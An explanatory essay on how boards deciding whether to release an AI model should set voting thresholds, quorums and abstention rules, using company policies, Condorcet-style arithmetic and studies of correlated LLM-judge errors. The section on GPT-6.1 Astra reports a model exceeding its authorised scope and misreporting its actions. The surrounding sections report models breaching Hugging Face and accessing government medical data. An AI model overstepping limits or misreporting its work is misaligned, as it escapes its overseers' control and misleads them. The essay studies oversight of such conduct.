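# Voting rules, quorums and abstention in board decisions to release an AI model

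## Who decides whether an AI model is released

Someone at the company that trained an AI model has to decide whether to release it. This is a go/no-go decision, a term from engineering, where *go* means releasing the model and *no-go* means not releasing it. Companies often attach conditions to a release, or open a model to a few customers first, but they still have to say yes or no to a specific proposal.

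A release decision can be wrong in two ways. A *false go* releases a model that the company should have held back, such as one that lets an amateur make a known biological weapon. A *false no-go* holds back a model that the company should have released, so people lose whatever good it would have done them. A false go tends to come to light because the harm is public, while a false no-go mostly stays hidden because nobody learns that the model would have been harmless if nobody outside the company ever uses it.

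One person or a group can decide whether to release a model. Members of a group will sometimes disagree, so the group needs a voting rule. The rule has to specify how many yes votes are needed to approve a release, how many members must take part, and how abstentions are treated. Two boards whose members hold the same opinions can reach opposite decisions because their rules differ on these points. AI companies have published a fair amount about who decides on releases, but almost nothing about how the votes are counted.

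### OpenAI's chain of decisions

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the procedure that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, follows for its most capable models. It covers severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three possible sources of such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research.

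OpenAI first runs automated evaluations on every frontier model it plans to release, and on some systems for internal use and some changes to existing models. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has reached a level of capability that OpenAI calls High or Critical, and it can ask for deeper research if the tests leave this unclear. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. A second document, the Safeguards Report, describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the risk that remains.

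The group can then state that it is confident in the safeguards and recommend release. Otherwise, it can ask for further evaluation of how well the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a release on different terms. The options do not include recommending that a model never be released, and OpenAI says the group will try to keep its advice "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

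OpenAI says only that the chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", without specifying how the group's members arrive at a common recommendation. This wording would allow the chair to follow a vote, overrule one, or decide without one. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and the members to renewable one-year terms.

The recommendation goes to that same leadership, which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. This person makes all final decisions, including the go/no-go decision and whether to accept any remaining risk, and may do so without waiting for the advisory group. The board of directors ranks above the chief executive and may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. OpenAI does not state in the framework how many directors must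 vote for a reversal, how many must attend, or how an abstention counts, and it gives no such rules for the advisory group either.

The chief executive decides first and can approve a release alone, but reversing that approval takes a group of directors who have to learn of the matter, meet and agree. If the directors split, or never meet, the chief executive's decision stands. The same is true of a decision not to release, which the board could also reverse, though it is harder to imagine a board ordering the release of a model that its chief executive considers too dangerous.

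The April 2025 text is old by industry standards, and OpenAI has said it wants to replace it. In May 2026 the company added a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures bring the risk down, and to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Under the document, a second board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, also oversees these risks for European purposes. On who decides, though, the document refers readers back to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, which sets out the chain just described. In announcing the new document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

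During the summer, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. OpenAI also concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 18 August the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to rate Astra as the company's first Critical model. No replacement seems to have appeared since, so the procedure of April 2025 is probably still in force. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team behind the procedure in July, but OpenAI answered that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

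### Other companies

Most large developers have a similar safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists accountability among the elements the policies share. The companies say they intend to set up internal and external oversight, but their policies differ on who makes the final decision.

The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the release decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before acting on a decision to deploy, they had to share it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. A majority of two people is both of them, so a disagreement would have needed some further rule. Under Google DeepMind's early 2025 framework, internal councils approved the company's response to a dangerous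 capability. Meta's framework from the same period gave the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Microsoft gave it to executive officers or their delegates.

None of the four companies stated a voting threshold, a quorum or a rule on abstention for release decisions in those documents, and OpenAI has not stated any in its own documents either. Companies revise such policies often, so the 2024 and 2025 versions may not reflect what each of them does at the end of 2026. This omission matters more for Google DeepMind and Meta than for the others, because a council or a leadership team needs a way to settle disagreements among its members.

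OpenAI and Microsoft also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve the release of either company's most capable models. A board with members from two companies, each with its own commercial interest in the decision, seems to need a careful voting rule more than most boards do. Neither company is known to have published one, and it is unclear what role the board still has.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

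On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to a model it had launched earlier that month, because Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. People expected a major improvement, especially in tasks that the model carries out without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, drawing on a report in The Wall Street Journal).

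Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stays within the scope its user has authorised and one of how it reports what it has done. These faults are more serious together than separately, because a model that oversteps its instructions and then misreports its actions is hard to catch. The results also bear directly on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which one accepted argument for a model's safety is that it has shown very few signs of deception.

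The public reports do not make clear who decided against release. Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. Under the published procedure, the chief executive or a designee was to decide on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. Although this is the best-documented recent decision by a leading company not to release a model, it is not known whether the group voted, whether anyone dissented, or whether the directors reviewed the outcome.

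Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for holding the model back but called it "incredibly worrying" that the choice was OpenAI's at all. Part of the argument concerns OpenAI's record. Its agents had repeatedly attacked outside organisations, and it had waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. The rest of the argument would apply to any company. Companies make money from having the best model on the market, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving well, a competitor may be less careful. Jackson wants governments to have the power to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

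The company decided against its commercial interest just before its annual developer conference, and one could cite this in defense of the present arrangement. Jackson grants the point but does not think it settles much. That seems right, because one decision not to release a model is weak evidence of how a company will decide when the test results are less clear or a rival's lead is larger.

If commercial pressure pushes every board member in the same direction, nine votes carry little more information than one, and a better voting rule inside the company would not fix that. If a regulator made the decision through a panel instead, it would still have to choose a voting threshold and a quorum.

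### What a voting board has to settle

The most direct treatment of voting rules for AI companies is *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, April 2023), which examines how a company could build a board that reduces the risks from its models. The paper defines an ethics board as a collective body intended to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation. Such a board may sit inside or outside the company and is distinct from the board of directors. Overseeing model releases is one of the tasks the paper considers for it, and Schuett, Reuel and Carlier expect virtually all such boards to decide by voting.

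A board can require more than half of the votes or a larger share, such as 67% or unanimity. It must also specify whether that share is of all members or only of those present. If seven members of a ten-person board attend, a simple majority is six votes under the first rule and four under the second. Meta's Oversight Board, an external body that rules on what may stay on Facebook and Instagram, uses the number of members present. The exact wording of the threshold also matters. On a board of nine, "two thirds" means six votes and "67%" means seven.

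A board's quorum can be anything from one member to all of them, though the law may set limits for some external boards. Schuett and colleagues consider it natural to set the quorum at the number of members who could form a majority. They note that a board can have different quorums for different kinds of decision, and that a decision made without a quorum may be void.

Board members may want to abstain because they feel badly informed, are uncertain, or mildly disapprove but do not want to oppose the proposal openly. A board can allow abstention always, never, or only for some decisions. Members of Meta's Oversight Board may abstain except when they deliberate on a case, which is the board's main work. The paper does not discuss how a board should count abstentions.

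Even a clear vote by an external board may not be final. The contract that binds the company to the board's decisions may let the company's directors override them, for instance if the directors reach the same majority among themselves as the board did. A seven-to-two vote would then be harder to override than a five-to-four vote, so members of the majority would have a reason to want a wide margin.

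Schuett and colleagues warn that if the required majority or the quorum is too high, a board may be unable to adopt certain decisions, which could bias it towards inaction. They also say that a board will respond badly to an emergency if it cannot call a meeting at short notice, or can do so only at the company's request.

The warning is sound, but the effect of board inaction on safety depends on whether a release needs the board's approval. If it does, an inactive board blocks releases, and demanding voting requirements lead to more false no-gos. If the company releases models unless the board objects, inaction lets every release through, and the same requirements lead to more false gos. OpenAI's directors are in the second position whenever the chief executive has decided to release a model, so a high threshold for reversing that decision would make the release harder to stop.

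### A board of nine

As an example, suppose that a company gives a nine-member board the power to release its models. Each member has one vote, nobody votes on behalf of anybody else, and the chair has no extra vote. Because nine is odd, a vote in which every member says yes or no cannot end in a tie. Real boards are mostly somewhat larger. Those that Schuett and colleagues list have between 7 members (the British half of an ethics council at Axon, a maker of police equipment) and 22 (Meta's Oversight Board).

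The *threshold* is the number or share of yes votes needed to release the model. For this board it is five, a majority of all members, unless an example changes it. The *quorum* is the minimum number of members who must attend, or must vote, for a decision to be valid. The *default outcome* is what happens to the model if the board reaches no valid decision. Here, the model stays unreleased.

A member can fail to vote yes or no in three ways, which people often confuse. *Abstention* means taking part in the meeting but voting neither yes nor no. *Absence* means not attending. *Recusal* means stepping out of one particular decision, usually because of a conflict of interest, such as shares in a rival company. Schuett and colleagues write that members with a conflict of interest must abstain, but "recuse themselves" would be more exact, because a member who abstains can still weigh the question,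 and a member with a conflict should have no influence on it.

The difference can decide whether a model is released. Suppose four members vote for release, three vote against, and two do not vote, and the board's charter treats a recused member as not present.

| The two members who do not vote | Members present | Rule: majority of all nine | Rule: majority of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| are absent | 7 | no-go (4 yes votes, 5 needed) | go (4 yes votes, 4 needed) |
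| abstain | 9 | no-go (4 yes votes, 5 needed) | no-go (4 yes votes, 5 needed) |
| recuse themselves | 7 | no-go (4 yes votes, 5 needed) | go (4 yes votes, 4 needed) |

Under a majority of those present, two undecided members block the release if they attend and allow it if they stay away, even though their opinion is the same in both cases. A board can instead require a majority of the *votes cast*, which counts only yes and no votes. The release then has four of seven votes, and the result is a go in every row.

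A member's *competence* is their probability of judging a question correctly. A member with a competence of one half does no better than a coin toss. A member is *pivotal* if their vote determines the outcome, given how the others vote. With a threshold of five on a board of nine, a member is pivotal when exactly four of the other eight vote yes. If three or fewer of the others vote yes, the model is not released, and if five or more do, it is released, whatever the ninth member does.

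A board may vote separately on each question that the release depends on (a *premise*), or only on the release itself (the *conclusion*). For GPT-6.1 Astra, "Does the model stay within its authorised scope?" and "Does it report its actions truthfully?" would be premises.

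## How many yes votes to require

Suppose that all nine members attend, nobody abstains, and everyone votes according to their own judgment. A model is *safe* here if the company should release it and *unsafe* if the company should hold it back. Each member has a competence of 0.7, so a member votes yes on a safe model with probability 0.7 and on an unsafe one with probability 0.3. Members also err independently, meaning that one member's mistake does not make another's any more likely. Real boards probably violate this last assumption, but it makes the arithmetic easiest to follow.

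On a board of $n$ members who each vote yes with probability $q$, the probability of at least $k$ yes votes, and so of a go, is

$$P(\text{go}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, q^{j}(1-q)^{n-j}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to pick the $j$ members who vote yes, and the rest of each term is the probability that exactly those members do so. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) used this formula to study how organisations accept and reject projects. The formula gives the share of unsafe models that the board releases when $q$ is 0.3, and the share of safe models that the board releases when $q$ is 0.7. The remaining safe models are false no-gos.

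| Yes votes required | False go (share of unsafe models released) | False no-go (share of safe models held back) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 53.7% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 27.0% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 27.0% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 53.7% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 80.4% |
| 9 | under 0.01% | 96.0% |

A simple majority approves about 10% of unsafe models and holds back about 10% of safe ones. If seven yes votes are required, the board approves only about 4 in 1,000 unsafe models, but it holds back more than half of the safe ones. Unanimity approves only 4% of safe models, though members may also stop voting according to their own judgment under that rule, which would change these figures. If one yes vote is enough, the board releases about 96% of unsafe models.

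If a charter states the threshold as a number of votes, adding board members can also raise the rate of false gos without any change to the rule. With a threshold of five votes, the rate roughly doubles, from 10% to 21%, when the board grows from nine members to eleven.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three members, about 90% with nine and about 98% with twenty-five. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, a majority vote is more likely to be right in a larger group than in a smaller one, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

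The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes the theorem as applying to a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is more than one half, and that voters err independently. It is usually stated by comparing groups with odd numbers of voters, because boards with an even number of members need a rule for ties.

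The competence assumption can fail for AI models. A board may be good at judging familiar dangers but bad at judging new ones, because the company's tests do not look for them. If each member has a 40% chance of judging some class of models correctly, a majority vote on a nine-member board is right only 27% of the time, and a larger board would be right even less often.

### When a false go costs more

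A simple majority treats releasing an unsafe model and holding back a safe one as equally bad errors. Few people would see them as equal if the model might help someone build a weapon. The best threshold then depends on how much worse the first error is, and on the *prior*, which is how likely the model was to be safe before anyone voted.

Each yes vote from an independent member with competence $p$ multiplies the odds that the model is safe by $p/(1-p)$, and each no vote divides them by the same number. At a competence of 0.7 that number is 7/3, or about 2.3. A yes and a no cancel out, so only the margin between them counts. Let $\pi$ be the prior probability that the model is safe, $C_G$ the cost of a false go and $C_N$ the cost of a false no-go. The board should release the model if the expected cost of releasing it is below the expected cost of holding it back. With $k$ yes votes out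 of $n$, this means

$$\pi\, C_N \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2k-n} > (1-\pi)\, C_G$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $k$ gives

$$k > \frac{n}{2} + \frac{\ln R}{2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}, \qquad R = \frac{(1-\pi)\,C_G}{\pi\, C_N}$$

The threshold is the smallest whole number that satisfies this. $R$ combines the prior and the losses from wrong decisions. If $R$ is 1, the formula gives a simple majority. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, proved the formula for equally competent members, and Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations*, derived the best rule in a more general framework.

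| $R$ | Best threshold for nine members with competence 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 0.43 to 2.3 | 5 |
| 2.3 to 12.7 | 6 |
| 12.7 to 69 | 7 |
| 69 to 377 | 8 |
| 377 to 2,050 | 9 |
| above 2,050 | hold the model back however the board votes |

Suppose that 95% of the models that reach the board are safe, that holding back a safe one costs 1 billion dollars, and that releasing an unsafe one costs 300 billion, which is in the range that OpenAI counts as severe harm. Then $R$ is about 16 and the board should require seven votes. The expected cost per proposal is 0.57 billion dollars with a threshold of seven, 0.64 billion with six and 1.58 billion with a simple majority. Never releasing anything would cost 0.95 billion. A board that picks six instead of seven loses little, so it only needs to know roughly whether a false go is three times or three hundred times as bad as holding back a safe model.

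The required margin of yes votes over no votes stays the same as the board grows. In this example the margin must exceed 3.3 votes, so a board of nine needs seven to two and a board of twenty-one needs thirteen to eight. A charter that fixed the share at seven ninths would require seventeen votes out of twenty-one, when thirteen would be enough. Sah and Stiglitz derived the same pattern, showing that when a member is equally likely to make either error, each additional member should raise the threshold by half a vote. They also found that the threshold should be closer to a simple majority when members are better judges. For the board of nine, the best threshold is eight votes if the members have a competence of 0.6, seven at 0.7 and six at 0.8.

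A board may also lean towards yes. Suppose that commercial pressure leads each member to approve 90% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones. Their average competence is still 0.7, but under a simple majority the board now releases half of all unsafe models and holds back almost no safe ones. Raising the threshold to seven cuts false gos to 9% and raises false no-gos to 5%. Seven is the best threshold here even if the two errors are equally bad and safe and unsafe models are equally common. So a company that expects its directors to lean towards release has a reason to require a supermajority that doesn't depend on how bad a false go would be.

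### Members of unequal competence

If some members judge better than others, the board should give their votes more weight. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that the best weight for a member with competence $p_i$ is

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Shapley and Grofman reached the same weights in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*. The board adds up the weights of the yes votes, subtracts those of the no votes, and releases the model if the result exceeds $\ln R$. A member with a competence of 0.5 has a weight of zero, and a member who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their yes counts as evidence against release.

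A specialist with a competence of 0.9 has a weight of 2.2, against 0.85 for a member at 0.7 and 0.41 for one at 0.6. If $R$ is 1 and the specialist sits with eight members at 0.6, seven of the eight must vote together to outvote the specialist. With only four such members, even all four cannot outvote the specialist, so the best rule is to let the specialist decide alone.

Companies would find it hard to weight votes by competence. Estimating a member's competence requires a record of past decisions with known right answers, and boards rarely learn that a model they blocked was safe. A member who voted no on everything would therefore look excellent unless someone could count the safe models that member had helped to block. Weighting also gives whoever assigns the weights considerable influence over the result. Equal votes are easier to defend, and they are almost as accurate if the members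 are of similar ability.

### Committees and chains of approval

Many companies pass the decision along a chain instead of putting it to one committee. The chain might run from a safety team to the chief executive and then to the directors, and each must approve the release before the next considers it. Sah and Stiglitz call this a hierarchy. It accepts exactly what a committee of the same people would accept if it required unanimity. If three people each judge a model correctly with probability 0.7, a chain of them releases 34% of safe models and 2.7% of unsafe ones, while a committee of the same three deciding by majority releases 78% and 22%.

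A chain saves work because a refusal ends the process. A chain of nine links would need on average 1.4 reviews for an unsafe model and 3.2 for a safe one, while a committee always needs nine. But a chain takes longer, because the reviews happen one after another. Sah and Stiglitz show that chains gain on committees as reviews become more expensive. If reviews cost almost nothing, a committee can never do worse than a chain, since it could require unanimity. A few more days of directors' time matter little next to the stakes of a frontier release, so the comparison probably favours a committee with a well-chosen threshold.

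OpenAI's procedure has several levels but is not a chain in this sense, because the chief executive can approve a release alone.

Sah and Stiglitz also analysed the opposite arrangement, which they call a polyarchy. A proposal goes from one unit to the next until one of them accepts it, so a single yes is enough.

### When one yes is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied groups in which any member can act alone and everyone wants what is best for all. Each of $N$ agents estimates the value $V^*$ of an initiative with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, the probability that at least one agent goes ahead is

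$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the errors. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. One agent acting alone makes the mistake 16% of the time. With four agents the probability that someone does is about 50%, and with nine it is 79%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, but the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and the most optimistic estimate in a large group is usually too high.

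The curse is more relevant between companies than within a board, because no sensible charter would let one director release a model. Suppose nine companies have each trained a model with the same dangerous ability, and each has a board like the one above. If the boards err independently, the probability that at least one company releases its model is 61% when every board decides by simple majority and 4% when every board requires seven votes. A company that considers only its own errors will therefore set its threshold too low. Even if most companies set high thresholds, one careless competitor can still release a model with the dangerous ability.

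Vetoes create the reverse problem, as Bostrom and colleagues point out with the example of the United Nations Security Council. When any member can block an initiative, the most pessimistic member decides, which is why requiring unanimity holds back 96% of safe models.

Their general remedy is a *principle of conformity*: people in such a position should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often. One way is to share their evidence and reasoning, though this may be slow, or dangerous if the evidence is sensitive. Another is for each person to correct their estimate by asking what the initiative would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, because their decision makes a difference only in that case. In one version of the model, two agents should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four agents only on an estimate above 1. A third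 way is for people to keep their own opinions but leave the decision to an institution, one designated person or a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, each person can imagine how it would go and follow the result. In simulations with five agents, a majority vote came close to the best possible outcome.

The main objection comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, and would presumably have lost a vote among the people who had access to them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not clear whether following their principle in the past would have done good on balance, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that other pressures used to hold people back too much, so the curse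 may have corrected for them. This answer seems good enough for model releases. Companies that profit from releasing models don't face the pressure to conform that Ellsberg did, and releasing a dangerous model's weights for anyone to download is harder to undo than most mistakes.

### When members make the same mistakes

All the figures so far are based on the assumption that members err independently. On a real board, members read the same test results, hear the same presentation and often have similar training. If the tests fail to detect a danger, every member relies on the same incomplete results.

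To see how much this matters, suppose that some AI models are easy to judge and that almost everyone misjudges others. Each AI model has its own probability of being judged correctly by any given member, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible distribution between 0 and 1) with mean $p = 0.7$. The spread of the distribution determines the correlation $\rho$ between any two members' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, used this method for a panel of three, with parameters $a = p(1-\rho)/\rho$ and $b = (1-p)(1-\rho)/\rho$. It gives the following errors for the board of nine.

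| Yes votes required | Error | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | false go | 9.9% | 21.6% | 26.4% |
| 5 | false no-go | 9.9% | 21.6% | 26.4% |
| 7 | false go | 0.4% | 6.9% | 14.2% |
| 7 | false no-go | 53.7% | 46.9% | 42.3% |
| 9 | false go | under 0.01% | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| 9 | false no-go | 96.0% | 81.7% | 67.4% |

When the correlation between members' errors is 0.4, a majority vote of nine is hardly better than one member, who errs 30% of the time. Adding members would help little, since even an infinitely large board would err 25% of the time. Correlation weakens supermajority rules the most. A board of nine that requires seven yes votes approves 4 of every 1,000 unsafe models if its members err independently, but 142 at this correlation.

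Correlation between members also changes the earlier advice on thresholds. Nine yes votes multiply the odds that a model is safe by about 2,050 if members are independent, but by only 24 at a correlation of 0.2 and by less than 8 at 0.4. In the example with a 300-billion-dollar harm, the expected cost of a threshold of seven rises from 0.57 billion dollars per proposal to 2.5 billion at a correlation of 0.4, far more than the cost of never releasing anything. No threshold solves this, because even a unanimous yes is too weak to justify the risk. The board would need better evidence about the model before the vote.

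*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2016) argues that independence and competence are in tension. On a board, a thorough common briefing makes every member a better judge but also makes their errors more alike. Suppose it raises competence from 0.7 to 0.8 and the correlation from 0.2 to 0.4. Under a simple majority, the rate of each error falls from 22% to 16%, so the briefing is worth having. If seven yes votes are required, false no-gos fall from 47% to 28%, but false gos rise slightly, from 6.9% to 7.8%. A board that relies on a supermajority to catch dangerous models may therefore benefit less from a shared briefing than it expects.

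### Measured correlations among AI reviewers

Nobody seems to have measured these correlations for boards that decide on AI models. Researchers have measured them for language models that act as reviewers. Developers already use such models to grade the outputs of other models, and a company might be tempted to add them to a release panel.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where chance would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

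The closest match to the imaginary board is a panel of nine language models from seven model families, which Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a figure into an effective number of independent votes:

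$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For this panel, the result is 2.2. The panel was right 72% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

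Newer models do not seem to be more independent of one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. The models' errors correlated at 0.56 on a general test and 0.60 on safety questions, so the three models, from three companies, were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On the safety questions, the models were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. Adding five smaller, weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of votes on the general test from 1.9 to 3.8, because the weaker models made different mistakes.

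Other measurements from 2026 also suggest that AI judges tend to make the same errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) estimated that panels of three were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. Zhang found a correlation of 0.96 among three models that gave daily advice on shares, but the models recommended buying almost every time, so they were almost certain to be right or wrong together. The figure is therefore weak evidence about reviewers who sometimes say no.

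A panel can still be worth having. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026) were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel did better than any single judge. In Kohli's study, the best single model did at least as well as the panel, but identifying that model requires knowing the right answers, which a board deciding whether to release a new AI model does not have.

People may be more independent than language models. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters on the same tasks. But the annotators answered separately, whereas directors receive the same documents and talk to each other. A board's level of independence could well be closer to that of the language models.

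An average correlation can also hide the worst problem, a group of members who are wrong together. Hossain and colleagues changed the right answers in one dataset so that a group of judges with a common bias was wrong together. The measured correlation between votes fell, and the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while the panel's decisions became less reliable. Similarly, suppose that four members of the board of nine always follow the chief executive, who has a competence of 0.7, and the other five judge independently. The average correlation is only 0.17, but a simple majority now errs 25% of the time, because whenever the four are wrong, all five of the others must be right for the board to decide correctly.

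## How abstentions are counted

The error rates worked out so far assume that every member votes yes or no. Once members abstain, the board also has to decide what a majority is a majority of. Vermeule (2005) says in *Absolute Voting Rules*, a legal study of the problem, that this choice can matter more than the choice of threshold. Suppose that only five of the nine members attend and all five vote. A simple majority of the votes cast requires three yes votes, a two-thirds majority of the votes cast requires four, and a simple majority of the whole board requires all five.

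### The counting rules

Let $Y$ be the number of yes votes, $N$ the number of no votes, $A$ the number of abstentions and $H$ the number of absent members, so that $Y+N+A+H=n$. In the earlier example, four of the board's nine members vote for release and three against. The table shows the result if the other two attend and abstain, and the result if they stay away.

| Rule | Condition for a go | Two abstain | Two are absent |
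|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | $Y > N$ | go | go |
| Majority of members present | $Y > \frac{1}{2}(Y+N+A)$ | no-go | go |
| Majority of all members | $Y > \frac{1}{2}n$ | no-go | no-go |
| Majority of members who do not abstain | $Y > \frac{1}{2}(n-A)$ | go | no-go |
| Abstention as consent | $Y+A > N$ | go | go |
| Two thirds of votes cast | $Y \geq \frac{2}{3}(Y+N)$ | no-go | no-go |
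| Lead of two | $Y-N \geq 2$ | no-go | no-go |

Parliaments differ in which of these rules they use. According to *Majorities with a quorum* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2010), Sweden's parliament decides by a majority of votes cast and Finland's by a majority of members present. The French and Spanish lower houses require a majority of all members for certain important laws. In Norway, members are expected to attend and must vote yes or no, so the three rules give the same result.

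Laruelle and Valenciano found no parliament that uses a majority of the members who do not abstain. The rationale for this rule is that members who attend and abstain have shown indifference, whereas absence doesn't reveal a member's view. In both columns of the table, the rule gives the opposite result to a majority of members present. It also has a built-in quorum, because a go is possible only if yes votes and abstentions together exceed half the membership.

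The voting rule determines whether and how an undecided member can avoid influencing the result. Under a majority of votes cast, the member can either abstain or stay away. Under a majority of members present, only staying away is neutral. Under a majority of all members who do not abstain, including those absent, only abstaining is neutral. If the board needs a majority of all members, an undecided member has no neutral option, because abstaining and staying away both have the same effect as voting no.

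If abstentions count as consent, four no votes and five abstentions would lead the board of nine to release a model that nobody had voted to release. Laruelle and Valenciano exclude such cases by requiring at least one yes vote. *Abstentions in the German Bundesrat and ternary decision rules* (Birkmeier, Käufl and Pukelsheim, 2011) recounts that in 1802 more Swiss voters rejected a new constitution than supported it, but it came into force because the authorities counted abstentions as yes votes.

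Requiring two thirds of votes cast and requiring a lead of two votes give the same results in the table, but the two rules can differ. A vote of five to three has a lead of two but falls short of two thirds. If one member votes yes and eight abstain, the proposal has all of the votes cast but a lead of only one.

### What each rule assumes about an abstention

Terzopoulou (2020), *Quota Rules for Incomplete Judgments*, sorts quota rules into classes and proves which properties distinguish them. The paper is in judgment aggregation, the theory of how a group combines its members' yes-or-no judgments on questions that may be logically connected. It assumes that members who abstain have no opinion on the question, and it does not distinguish abstention from absence. A rule that requires a majority of members present therefore fits the classification only once attendance is known.

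A rule can require a fixed number of yes votes, $Y \geq a$, such as five out of nine. Under such a rule, an abstention has the same effect as a no vote.

A rule can instead require yes votes to lead no votes by at least a fixed number, $Y-N \geq m$. An abstention then lies halfway between a yes and a no, since changing a no to an abstention improves the lead by one vote, and changing the abstention to a yes improves it by one more. A majority of votes cast is the case $m = 1$. Terzopoulou suggests that a large fixed lead might have suited the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which fewer than 1.3 million votes separated the two sides.

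The broadest class lets the threshold vary with the number of votes cast, $k=Y+N$. The condition is $Y \geq a_k$, where the board can choose a different $a_k$ for each $k$, so an abstention can work as a no, as a yes or as something in between. Two thirds of votes cast is an example. One could also write a varying threshold as a lead, but this adds nothing new, because

$$Y \geq a_k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad Y-N \geq 2a_k-k$$

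With seven votes cast, for instance, "at least five yes votes" and "a lead of at least three" are the same requirement.

Terzopoulou separates the classes by axioms, which are properties that one might want a voting rule to have. Three of them hold for every quota rule:

- *Anonymity*: it does not matter which member casts which vote.
- *Weak independence*: the result on a question depends only on who votes yes and who votes no on that question.
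- *Weak monotonicity*: a member who switches from no to yes never turns a go into a no-go.

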